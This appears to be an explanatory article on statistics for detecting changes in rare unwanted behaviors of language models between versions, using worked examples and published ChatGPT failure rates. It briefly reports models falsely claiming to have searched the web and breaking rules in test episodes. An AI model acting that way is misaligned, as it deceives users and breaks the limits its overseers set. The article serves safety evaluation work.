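# Detecting Changes in Rare AI Behaviors Between Model Versions

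## What does it mean to say that a rare behavior changed between two versions?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, composes its replies partly by chance, so the same request sent twice usually gets two different answers. On rare occasions, an answer contains something the developer does not want, such as dangerous advice or a false claim to have searched the web. The rate of such a behavior might be one reply in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. A rare behavior has changed between two versions of a model if this rate is different. Developers cannot observe the rate directly. They can only count the bad replies in a sample, and the count would probably differ if they repeated the check. Statistical methods help them distinguish a change in the rate from chance variation in the counts.

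### Why developers compare each version with the last

OpenAI released at least four versions of its GPT-5 Thinking model between August 2025 and March 2026, and the rates of unwanted behaviors rose and fell between versions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured several of these behaviors in real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. They argue that the simplest question for a release decision is whether a behavior will become more or less common. This fits the developer's choice, which is between the new version and the one already in service.

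Another reason is technical. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate depends on the model, but also on how the tester draws out the behavior and samples the prompts, and on the rule for deciding that a reply is harmful. A stricter rule raises the rate even when the model is unchanged, so a single number such as "1%" is hard to interpret on its own. If the developer gives both versions the same kind of prompts and scores them by the same rule, a difference between the two rates is much easier to attribute to the models.

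The evidence gives developers little reason to skip the measurement and assume that a new version will behave much like its predecessor. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers rule-breaking by 44 model versions in 2,640 test episodes. For the 38 versions with a predecessor in the sample, using the predecessor's rate as the forecast gave an average error of 18.3 percentage points. Using the average rate of the model's family gave an average error of 24.4 points, but the data could not establish that the predecessor was the better guide. Errors this large mean that the rule-breaking was far from rare, so the figures do not carry over directly to behaviors that occur at a rate of one in 100,000.

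### Why one in 100,000 matters

A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies is usually negligible for a model that answers a few thousand requests, but popular chatbots answer far more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Users were then sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message gets one reply, the behavior would occur about 25,000 times a day, and doubling its rate would add another 25,000.

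Those figures are probably too low by now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported 1.2 billion in November 2026 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the number of messages per user stayed the same, a failure rate of one in 100,000 messages would mean roughly 43,000 failures a day. The severity depends on the type of failure, since 43,000 sets of instructions for self-harm would be much worse than the nuisance of 43,000 clumsy medical disclaimers.

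A test before release may cover thousands of examples, while the released model handles billions of queries a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* treats this mismatch as a central difficulty in testing. If a model fails in one of every 100,000 replies on average, a test of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of finding no failures. If the rate doubles, the chance is still 98%, so the developer would almost certainly see the same clean result from both versions.

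### A worked example: 10 failures, then 20

The statistics are easier to follow at a higher rate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials on the old version of a model and finds 10 failures, then runs 1,000 trials on the new version and finds 20. A *trial* is one independent opportunity for the behavior to occur, usually one model reply or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with software tools). Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the odds in another. A *failure* is a trial in which the unwanted behavior occurs. The observed *rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is 1% for the old version (the base rate) and 2% for the new one.

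The rate has apparently doubled. But if the developer ran the old version through a fresh set of 1,000 trials, the count might be 7, or 13. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this scatter. For a rate $p$ estimated from $n$ independent trials it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 0.31 percentage points for the old version and 0.44 for the new. In counts, that is a scatter of about 3 failures around the 10 and about 4 around the 20.

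A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range of plausible values for the true rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 0.4% to 1.6% for the old version and 1.1% to 2.9% for the new. The formula is rough when failures are this few, but it is good enough for a first look. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Readers should check what a chart's error bars show, because many, including those of Williams and colleagues, extend only one standard error to either side. That range captures the true value only about two times in three.

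The two intervals overlap, and it is tempting to conclude from this that the versions do not differ. That inference is unsafe. Had the new version failed 22 times, the intervals would still have overlapped, yet the standard test would have found a difference. The sound procedure is to work with the difference itself. Its standard error combines the two separate ones:

$$\sqrt{0.31^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 0.54 \text{ percentage points}$$

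The observed rise is 1 point, so the 95% interval for the true change runs from −0.06 to +2.06 points, which just includes zero.

A significance test of the same data starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that both versions have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is 30 failures in 2,000 trials, or 1.5%. If both versions fail at that rate, the difference between two runs of 1,000 trials has a standard error of 0.54 points, so the observed gap of 1 point is 1.84 standard errors. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 7 times in 100. This probability is the *p-value*. It is 0.066 in this two-proportion test, and tests designed for small counts give somewhat different values.

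The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if nothing changed. People often misread it as the probability that nothing changed, which can be very different. If earlier releases had nearly always made this behavior worse, 20 failures against 10 would be fairly convincing evidence that it had worsened, whatever the p-value.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In the running example, it is slightly above 0.05. With 21 failures instead of 20, the same test gives 0.046, so one reply out of 2,000 would have changed the verdict from "no significant change" to "significant increase". This is a good reason to report the interval as well as the verdict.

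### False alarms, missed changes and power

This kind of test can make two errors. A *false alarm* is a finding of change when the true rates are equal. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5 in 100 comparisons of versions with identical rates will produce a false alarm. A *missed change* is a failure to find a change when the true rates differ. Its probability depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a true change of a stated size.

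In the running example, suppose that the true failure rates are 1% for the old version and 2% for the new one. With 1,000 trials each, the new version must show about 11 more failures than the old one for the difference to be significant, but the expected excess is only 10. The test's power is therefore about 45%, so a developer using it would miss a safety regression (a rise in the rate of an unwanted behavior) of this size slightly more than half the time. When the rate has not changed, the test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

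A negative result is weaker evidence of no change when the test has low power. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that models had improved themselves, gives the rule that researchers should state the power whenever a comparison finds no change, because the finding is uninformative without it. "We found no significant increase" is weak reassurance from a test that would miss a doubling 55% of the time. Kaur recounts that early drug approvals relied on the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials with adequate power.

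A design like this one can also exaggerate positive results. Only an observed rise of about one percentage point or more can reach significance, so if the true rise is half a point, any significant result will overstate it by a factor of roughly two or more.

Developers can do these calculations before they run any trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems that write software, recommends doing a power analysis before commissioning an evaluation. This analysis can calculate how many trials are needed to detect a given change. If the number of trials is fixed, it can instead calculate the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that the design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

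### Why failures count for more than trials

One might expect 1,000 trials to be a lot of data. For a rare behavior it is not, because nearly all the information about relative change comes from the failures. The formula for the standard error shows why. Dividing it by the rate gives the error as a fraction of the rate itself:

$$\frac{\text{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

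Here $k$ is the number of failures. The factor $1-p$ drops out because it is close to 1 when failures are rare, and $np$ is the expected number of failures in $n$ trials. So 10 failures give a relative standard error of about 32%, 20 give 22% and 100 give 10%. The developer needs four times as many failures to halve the relative error.

The last expression no longer contains the number of trials, so ten failures in 1,000 trials and ten in a million give estimates of the failure rate with the same relative precision. The number of trials also matters little when comparing two versions. If one version fails 10 times and the other 20 times, the p-value is 0.066 with 1,000 trials per version and 0.068 with a million. Observing more failures makes a difference easier to detect. With 100 failures against 200 in 10,000 trials each, the rates are still 1% and 2%, as in the 1,000-trial case, but the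 p-value is below one in a hundred million.

In *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) found the same pattern in a related problem, testing whether a rare event is associated with another variable. In one simulation, they held the number of events at 100 and increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000. Adding observations without events did little to raise the power, which leveled off well below 100%.

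More trials help because they produce more failures to count. At a failure rate of 1%, a developer can expect 100 failures from 10,000 trials. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same number of failures takes about 10 million trials. A single sample can therefore give a more precise estimate for one behavior than for another. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies from real traffic. In a sample of that size, hateful content at 39 per 100,000 yields about 270 failures and a relative standard error of 6%, while extremist content at 4.6 per 100,000 yields about 32 failures and a relative standard error of 18%.

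A large number of trials with few failures still shows that the rate is low. Ten failures in a million trials give an estimated rate of around one in 100,000, with a relative error of 32%, which rules out anything near one in a hundred.

### How high, whether different, and whether safe enough

Much confusion about rare behaviors comes from using the evidence for one of three questions to answer another. The first is how high the new version's rate is, which an estimate with its interval answers without any data from the old version. In the running example, the estimate is 2%, with a plausible range from 1.1% to 2.9%. The second is whether the two versions differ. This depends on the gap between their rates, and the data in the example don't settle it. The third is whether the new version is acceptably safe. Statistics alone can't answer this, because somebody has to decide beforehand how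 high a rate, or how large a worsening, would be tolerable for this particular harm.

Any combination of answers is possible. If two versions each fail 200 times in 10,000 trials, the data show no difference between them, but a 2% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a made-up book title and is plainly intolerable when it is working instructions for a weapon. If one version fails 100 times in 10 million trials and the next fails 200 times in the same number of trials, the rise is beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the new rate is two in 100,000, which a developer might accept if the failure is mild or the model is much better in other ways.

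The most common mistake is to conclude from "no significant difference" that the new version is no less safe. In the running example, a true rise of 2 percentage points, which would triple the old rate, fits the data about as well as no rise. To show that the new version is no worse, the developer has to rule out every increase large enough to matter. With 1,000 trials per version, the developer can do that here only if a rise of more than 2 points counts as harmless.

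Kaur says acceptable safety requires not only adequate power but also that the test inputs represent what the model will encounter in use and that good results extend beyond the particular prompts tested. Running more trials cannot ensure either of these last two conditions. A developer could measure the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts to three decimal places and still know little about the rate among a billion users who write their own prompts.

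## Should the change be stated as a difference or as a ratio?

In the running example, failures rise from 10 to 20. The *absolute difference*, the new rate minus the old rate, is one percentage point. The *rate ratio*, the new rate divided by the old rate, is 2. Both are correct, but a one-point rise and a doubling leave different impressions, and the impressions differ more as the behavior gets rarer.

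A third measure, the *odds ratio*, turns up often because logistic regression, a standard method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, produces it. The odds of a failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. If $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\times\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

The last factor is close to 1 when both rates are low, so the odds ratio nearly equals the rate ratio. When a rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the odds ratio is 2.02, and when it doubles from one to two in 100,000, the odds ratio is 2.00002. The difference is larger at higher rates. Doubling from 20% to 40% gives an odds ratio of 2.67. The odds ratio for a whole population can also differ from the odds ratio in every subgroup. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in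 which it is about 0.17 among both women and men but 0.26 for everyone together. For rare behaviors, the odds ratio provides no useful information beyond the rate ratio, which is easier to explain.

### An interval for the ratio

The interval for a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change. The relative error of a rate, about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ failures, is also roughly the error of its logarithm. The errors of the two rates then combine as they do for a difference. With $a$ failures in $n_0$ trials of the old version and $b$ failures in $n_1$ trials of the new one,

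$$\text{SE}(\ln \text{ratio}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

For 10 failures against 20, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.39. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the 95% interval runs from 0.69 − 0.76 to 0.69 + 0.76, which converts back to a ratio between 0.94 and 4.3. The data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a fourfold rise.

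The standard error in this formula depends mostly on the smaller count. With 2 failures from the old version and 32 from the new one, the standard error is 0.73, and an unlimited number of trials on the new version would only reduce it to 0.71. A developer who wants a precise ratio therefore needs enough failures from both versions, including the old one that is about to be retired.

### Extremism and sexual content in GPT-5.4

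Two changes can rank differently depending on whether they are stated as ratios or as differences. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled, extremist content (praise, propaganda, recruitment or assistance for extremist causes) rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, while disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2. Extremist content grew more as a ratio (5.6 times against 1.2 times), but sexual content grew more in absolute terms (21.5 more failures per 100,000 replies against 3.8 more).

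The ratio and the difference also differ in uncertainty. Williams and colleagues publish the rates and the approximate number of conversations, about 200,000 for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, but not the failure counts. If one reply was graded per conversation, the extremism rates come from about 2 failures for GPT-5.2 and 32 for GPT-5.4. The interval for the ratio would then be, very roughly, from just above 1 to about 25, and the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 6 per 100,000. For sexual content, the counts would be about 177 and 771, and the intervals would be 1.06 to 1.46 for the ratio and 6 to 37 per 100,000 for the difference.

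These intervals are a reconstruction, and the assumption behind them can't be right for every model. The published extremism rate for GPT-5 is 0.1 per 100,000, also with about 200,000 conversations, but a single failure in 200,000 replies would be 0.5 per 100,000. Either the true denominators are larger or the rates are weighted, and we could tell which from the failure counts.

### The case for each measure

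The absolute difference is what matters for harm, because the expected extra harm from a new version is that difference times the number of replies times the average harm of one failure. Over a billion replies, the rises above amount to 38,000 more extremist replies and 215,000 more sexual ones. The average extremist reply would have to be about 5.7 times as harmful as the average sexual one for the two increases to do equal damage. A developer might well decide that it is, but the rate ratio doesn't help with that judgment about severity.

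The ratio is more useful as a warning sign. An extra 3.8 failures per 100,000 would be indistinguishable from noise for fabricated facts, which occurred 268 times per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. For extremism, the same increase is nearly sixfold, which suggests that something in training changed how the model handles the subject. If so, the next version could continue the trend. Williams and colleagues also prefer ratios, because they care less about absolute errors in a forecast than about multiplicative errors large enough to change how many incidents a developer should expect. Most of their analysis therefore uses a symmetric factor, the larger rate divided by the smaller, so that doubling and halving both count as 2.

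The ratio is noisiest where the behavior is rarest. Of the nine content categories that Williams and colleagues compared across all the releases, extremism was the rarest in the older version in every comparison and had the largest relative change: up 17.9 times, then down 2.5 times, then up 5.6 times. Some of that variation is expected by chance when there are only a handful of failures. In real traffic, the ratio may also change because users asked for more extremist material in March than in January. A large ratio on a small base is a good reason to collect more data on that behavior before deciding whether training went wrong.

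### Does a ratio carry over from tests to real use?

Developers often measure failures on prompts chosen to be difficult, where the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. If the test multiplies every version's failure rate by the same factor, say 100, that factor cancels in the ratio, so a doubling on the test means a doubling in deployment. The difference, however, comes out 100 times too large. This is the main argument for ratios in safety testing, and it depends on the factor staying the same from one version to the next.

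Medical researchers have long debated the same problem, because doctors have to apply trial results to patients whose risk differs from that of the participants. In one of Colnet and colleagues' examples, a blood-pressure treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a five-year risk of 1.5% and in those with a risk of 20%. The absolute reduction was therefore 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group and 8 in the high-risk group. Even so, Colnet and colleagues show that the difference usually needs adjustment for fewer characteristics of the population, and that the ratio has the advantage only in special cases, such as when the effect is the same relative size in every group.

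Whether the ratio or the difference is stable may depend on the direction of the change. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, revives an argument that Sheps made in 1958. A beneficial treatment acts on people who would otherwise have died, so it tends to prevent a stable fraction of deaths, and the ratio of death rates is stable. A harmful exposure acts on people who would otherwise have lived, so the ratio of survival rates is stable instead. When deaths are rare, a stable survival ratio means that the absolute difference in death rates is also nearly stable.

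By this argument, a fix that prevents half of a language model's failures would halve the failure rate on both easy and hard prompts. A new flaw that spoils 5 in every 100,000 otherwise acceptable replies would add about 5 failures per 100,000 on both. On ordinary prompts with a base rate of 1 per 100,000, the rate would rise sixfold, to 6 per 100,000. On hard prompts with a base rate of 1%, it would rise from 1,000 to 1,005 per 100,000, which no realistic test would detect. If regressions work like this, a ratio near 1 on hard prompts does little to rule out a large relative increase on ordinary prompts.

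The argument needs strong assumptions, which *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) spells out. The change must only cause failures or only prevent them, and whatever makes a case susceptible to the change must be unrelated to that case's existing risk. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a retrained model. Retraining usually fixes some failures and creates others. A model that has become more willing to comply will probably fail most on the prompts that were already risky, which makes the effect closer to a stable ratio.

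OpenAI's figures allow a direct check, because Williams and colleagues list failure rates both in production and on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The ratios below are calculated from their rounded rates, except the production ratio for extremism, which is the published figure.

| Category | Test rate, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Test ratio | Production rate per 100,000 | Production ratio |
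|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 1.1 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 2.7 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.2 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 1.9 | 11.4 → 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 1.7 | 88.7 → 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 3.8 | 7.2 → 12.3 | 1.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 1.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 0.28 | 5.0 → 3.7 | 0.74 |
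| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 0 | 13.2 → 11.4 | 0.86 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | undefined | 0.8 → 4.6 | 5.6 |

The ratio between versions in the test matched the ratio in production well for harassment and tolerably for hate. The test exaggerated the change in most other categories, showed a change in the wrong direction for violent wrongdoing, and found no failures in either version for extremism. Absolute differences matched far less well. For hate, the test rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, or 3,600 per 100,000, about 170 times the rise in production. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.1 documentation that error rates on a set of difficult prompts like these do not represent average traffic. The ratio is better than the difference for moving from test to deployment, but on this evidence it is not accurate enough to forecast the size of a change.

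More typical prompts might make the assumption safer. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production. The rates were close to proportional, with a slope of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.65. This supports using ratios only indirectly, because the fit pools common and rare behaviors and could look good even if the factor linking test rates to production rates changed between versions. The individual errors were also large. Covering 95% of the predictions took a margin of a factor of about 11 in either direction, which is wider than nearly every change between versions in the GPT-5 series.

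### When one count is zero

The usual calculation for a ratio doesn't work when either version has no failures. If the old count is zero, it requires dividing by zero. If the new count is zero, the ratio is 0, but its standard error contains 1/0 and the upper limit of the interval is infinite. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021) point out in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* that a fall from 10% to 1% can count as strong evidence of improvement, while a fall from 10% to 0% in a study of the same size seems to yield no usable interval. The problem is the formula, since the data contain plenty of information. For 10 failures in 100 trials against none in 100, counting one of the successes as a failure gave an upper limit of 0.77 for the ratio, and a method that uses the odds ratio as a stand-in gave 0.31, both below 1.

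A common remedy is *Jeffreys smoothing*, which Williams and colleagues use. It adds half a failure and one trial to each version, so that the estimated rate becomes

$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1}$$

The smoothed rate is never exactly zero, so the ratio is always finite. But adding half a failure is a convention, and with small counts the ratio depends largely on that choice. Suppose the old version fails 0 times in 1,000 trials and the new version fails 5 times. Jeffreys smoothing gives a ratio of 5.5/0.5, or 11. Laplace smoothing, an older rule that adds one failure and two trials, gives 6. Adding only a tenth of a failure gives 51. The absolute difference is 0.50 percentage points under all three rules. Smoothing matters little with larger counts. If the old version fails 100 times and the new version 200 times in 10,000 trials each, both named rules give a ratio between 1.99 and 2.

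Unequal sample sizes can also distort the ratio. If one version had no failures in 200,000 trials and the next had none in 700,000, Jeffreys smoothing would give rates of 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000. The new version would appear 71% safer only because the developer had tested it more. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* includes a correction that avoids this by adding failures in proportion to each group's share of the trials, so that two zero counts give a ratio of exactly 1. It is still safer to report the zeros and give the ratio only as a one-sided limit.

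### What to report

"A 50% reduction" could describe a fall from 2 failures to 1 or from 2,000 to 1,000. If both versions had the same number of trials, the larger counts put the reduction between about 46% and 54%. With the smaller counts, the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 5.5 times the old one. The percentage also leaves out how many failures the change prevents. Over a billion replies, halving a rate of 2% prevents 10 million failures, while halving a rate of 2 in 100,000 prevents 10,000.

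Developers do report changes as ratios. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in production traffic. That may be a large improvement, but readers would need the old rate of unsatisfactory replies and the number of such conversations to work out how many replies improved.

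The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving both an absolute and a relative measure. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials do so, although relative measures can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* is more lenient, accepting that the event rates in each group plus either measure can be enough. For rare failures in AI models, the rates alone are not enough, as the extremism figures show, because a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 might be based on two failures or two hundred.

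A complete report gives the number of failures and trials for each version, and the difference and the ratio with an interval for each. This fits in one sentence: "The old version failed in 10 of 1,000 trials and the new version in 20 of 1,000, a rise of 1.0 percentage point (95% interval −0.1 to 2.1) and a rate ratio of 2.0 (0.9 to 4.3)." A reader who prefers a different interval or smoothing rule can recalculate everything else from the four counts.

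## How many trials does it take to detect a change?

In the running example, a test with 1,000 trials per version would detect a true rise from 1% to 2% only about 45% of the time. To detect it the usual 80% of the time, a developer needs about 2,316 trials per version. If the behavior is ten times rarer, detecting a doubling takes about ten times as many trials.

### Deriving the formula

The formula has four inputs: the significance threshold, the power, the old rate, and the new rate that the developer wants to detect. Choosing the new rate requires a judgment about what matters, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) remind surgeons in *Statistical primer* that a statistician cannot make that judgment for them.

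Let $p_0$ be the old rate and $p_1$ the new one, and suppose each version gets $n$ trials. The observed difference between the rates then scatters around the true difference with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a change when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would land beyond the threshold only half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 80% of the time. The two distances add up:

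$$|p_1-p_0| = (1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE} = 2.80\times\text{SE}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, reaches its own formula by the same route. Substituting the standard error and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so $n$ is about 2,316. With that many trials, an observed rise of about 0.7 percentage points is enough for significance.

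Changing the power or using a one-sided test changes only the first factor. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires 34% more trials. At 80% power, a one-sided test, which can detect a change in only one direction, replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and requires 21% fewer trials.

Textbooks differ slightly on the formula. Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give the version above and point out that others use an average of the two rates in the significance term. Hickey and colleagues' formula uses this average and gives 2,319 trials instead of 2,316. Planning for a ratio makes a little more difference, because the old rate in the denominator is also an estimate. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) treats this complication separately. On the logarithmic scale that suits ratios, detecting a doubling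 from 1% takes about 2,420 trials.

### How the number grows

The table gives the trials needed *for each version*, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Old rate | Rises by a fifth | Rises by half | Doubles | Halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42,700 | 7,750 | 2,316 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 431,000 | 78,400 | 23,500 | 47,100 |
| 0.01% | 4.3 million | 785,000 | 235,000 | 471,000 |
| 0.001% | 43 million | 7.8 million | 2.35 million | 4.7 million |

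Each step down the table multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. Detecting a rise of one fifth takes about 18 times as many trials as detecting a doubling, so catching a modest regression takes nearly as many trials as catching a doubling in a behavior 20 times rarer.

Confirming that a fix has halved a failure rate takes twice as many trials as detecting that a new version has doubled it from the same starting point, because halving a 1% rate changes it by only half a percentage point, while doubling it changes it by a full point.

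The size of the change can matter more than the rarity of the behavior. In Williams and colleagues' production figures, hateful content more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and detecting a true change of that size takes about 99,000 independent replies per version. Harassment was three times as common but rose by only 13%, and detecting that change takes about 1.7 million replies per version.

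### Counting failures instead of trials

At low rates the formula becomes simpler. The factors $1-p_0$ and $1-p_1$ are then close to 1, which leaves

$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{p_0+p_1}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $p_0+p_1$ turns trials into expected failures, since $n(p_0+p_1)$ is the number of failures that the two versions should produce between them. If $R$ is the rate ratio $p_1/p_0$, the total is

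$$\text{failures needed} \approx 7.85\times\left(\frac{R+1}{R-1}\right)^2$$

The number of failures needed depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Detecting a tripling takes 31 failures in total, a doubling about 70, a 50% increase 196, and a 20% increase 950. The number is the same for $R$ and $1/R$, so detecting a halving also takes about 70 failures. It requires more trials only because failures occur less often.

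To convert failures back into trials, the developer divides the number of failures by the sum of the two versions' failure rates. If the rate doubles from 1 in 50,000, the sum is 3 in 50,000, so seeing 70 failures requires roughly 1.2 million trials of each version.

Medical researchers use nearly the same rule to plan trials. According to Zhang and Hattori (2026), in *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events*, the standard formula for two equal groups is $4\times7.85/(\ln R)^2$, which gives 65, 191 and 945 events for the three ratios above. These numbers differ slightly from ours because the formula assumes a small effect. Our rule also closely matches a calculation for influenza vaccine trials. *The feasibility of pragmatic influenza vaccine randomized controlled real-world trials* reports that detecting a 10% reduction with 80% power takes at least 200,000 people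 if 1.5% of the comparison group have the event. If those people were split into two equal groups, there would be about 2,850 events, and our rule gives about 2,830.

The rule also protects against a bad guess about the base rate. Suppose a developer expects the old version to fail 1% of the time and plans 2,316 trials per version, but the true rate is 0.4%. If the new version doubled that rate, the two versions would produce only about 28 failures in total, and the power would be about 42%. The developer could instead run the two versions side by side until they had produced about 70 failures between them. That would take about 5,900 trials per version and keep the power near 80%.

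Clinical researchers call this an *event-driven* design. Zhang and Hattori stress that a wrong assumption about how often events occur makes such a study longer but not underpowered. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* notes the drawback that nobody knows at the start when the study will end. The developer must also decide when to stop based only on the combined count, because stopping when the gap between the versions looks large would produce extra false alarms.

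### Where the approximation breaks down

The failures rule overestimates the number of trials needed when failures are common. Its estimate is 2% higher than the full formula's when the failure rate doubles from 1%, 20% higher when it doubles from 10%, and 100% higher when it doubles from 30%.

Very large changes cause a different problem for both the rule and the full formula, because detecting them takes so few failures that the normal distribution describes the counts poorly. For a tenfold rise, the rule requires about 12 failures in total, about one of them from the old version, while Zhang and Hattori's formula requires about 6. When two reasonable approximations differ this much, the developer should trust neither and calculate the power exactly or by simulation.

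With more failures, the approximation works better than its error for a single count would suggest. Cundill and Alexander measured how far the normal distribution departs from the true distribution of a single count, and found the error non-negligible for rates of about 1% to 5%. They then simulated comparisons between two groups, with 10,000 artificial datasets for each design and a planned power of 90%. For base rates of 5%, 10% and 50%, the actual power was close to 90% or slightly above it. One likely reason is that subtracting one skewed count from another cancels much of the skew.

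Those simulations did not include failure rates as low as one in 10,000, but at low rates the approximation's accuracy, like the p-value, depends mainly on the number of failures. Some tests for small counts are more conservative than the one assumed here and need somewhat more data.

All of these calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Zhang and Hattori warn that a study can be underpowered if its events are correlated, such as when a patient who has had one event is likely to have another. Repeated replies to the same prompt create the same problem.

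### Why rare behaviors need more trials

Low rates are much less noisy than high ones in absolute terms, so extra noise at low rates does not explain the large numbers in the table. The scatter depends on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and only 0.0099 at 1%. Detecting a half-point change takes about 4,670 trials per version when the rate goes from 1% to 0.5%, and about 157,000 when it goes from 50% to 50.5%.

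Rare behaviors need more trials because the changes that matter are small in absolute terms. Detecting a rise in a model's accuracy on a test from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 questions per version. A failure rate of 1% can fall by at most one point. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a doubling adds only a hundredth of a point, and detecting it takes 235,000 trials per version. Detecting a change of the same size at an accuracy of 50% would take about 390 million trials per version, but hardly anyone would care about a change in accuracy that small.

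Advice about the size of ordinary tests therefore applies poorly to rare behaviors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 questions detect a three-percentage-point difference between two models. For a behavior with a 1% failure rate, detecting a three-point rise would take only about 420 trials per version, but that rise would quadruple the rate, and a developer would want to detect much smaller increases. With 1,000 trials per version, the smallest rise detectable with 80% power is from 1% to about 2.7%.

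### When the old version has more trials

If a developer has to divide a fixed budget between two versions, an equal split is nearly the best one. For a doubling from 1%, the most efficient division gives the old version about 1,870 trials and the new one about 2,630, which saves only 3% of the total. In practice, however, the old version may have been in service for months and have a large sample already. With $n_0$ old trials and $n_1$ new ones, the condition for 80% power becomes

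$$(p_1-p_0)^2 = 7.85\times\left[\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}\right]$$

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives the following numbers.

| Old trials | New trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,900 |
| 2,316 | 2,316 |
| 5,000 | 1,820 |
| 10,000 | 1,670 |
| 100,000 | 1,550 |

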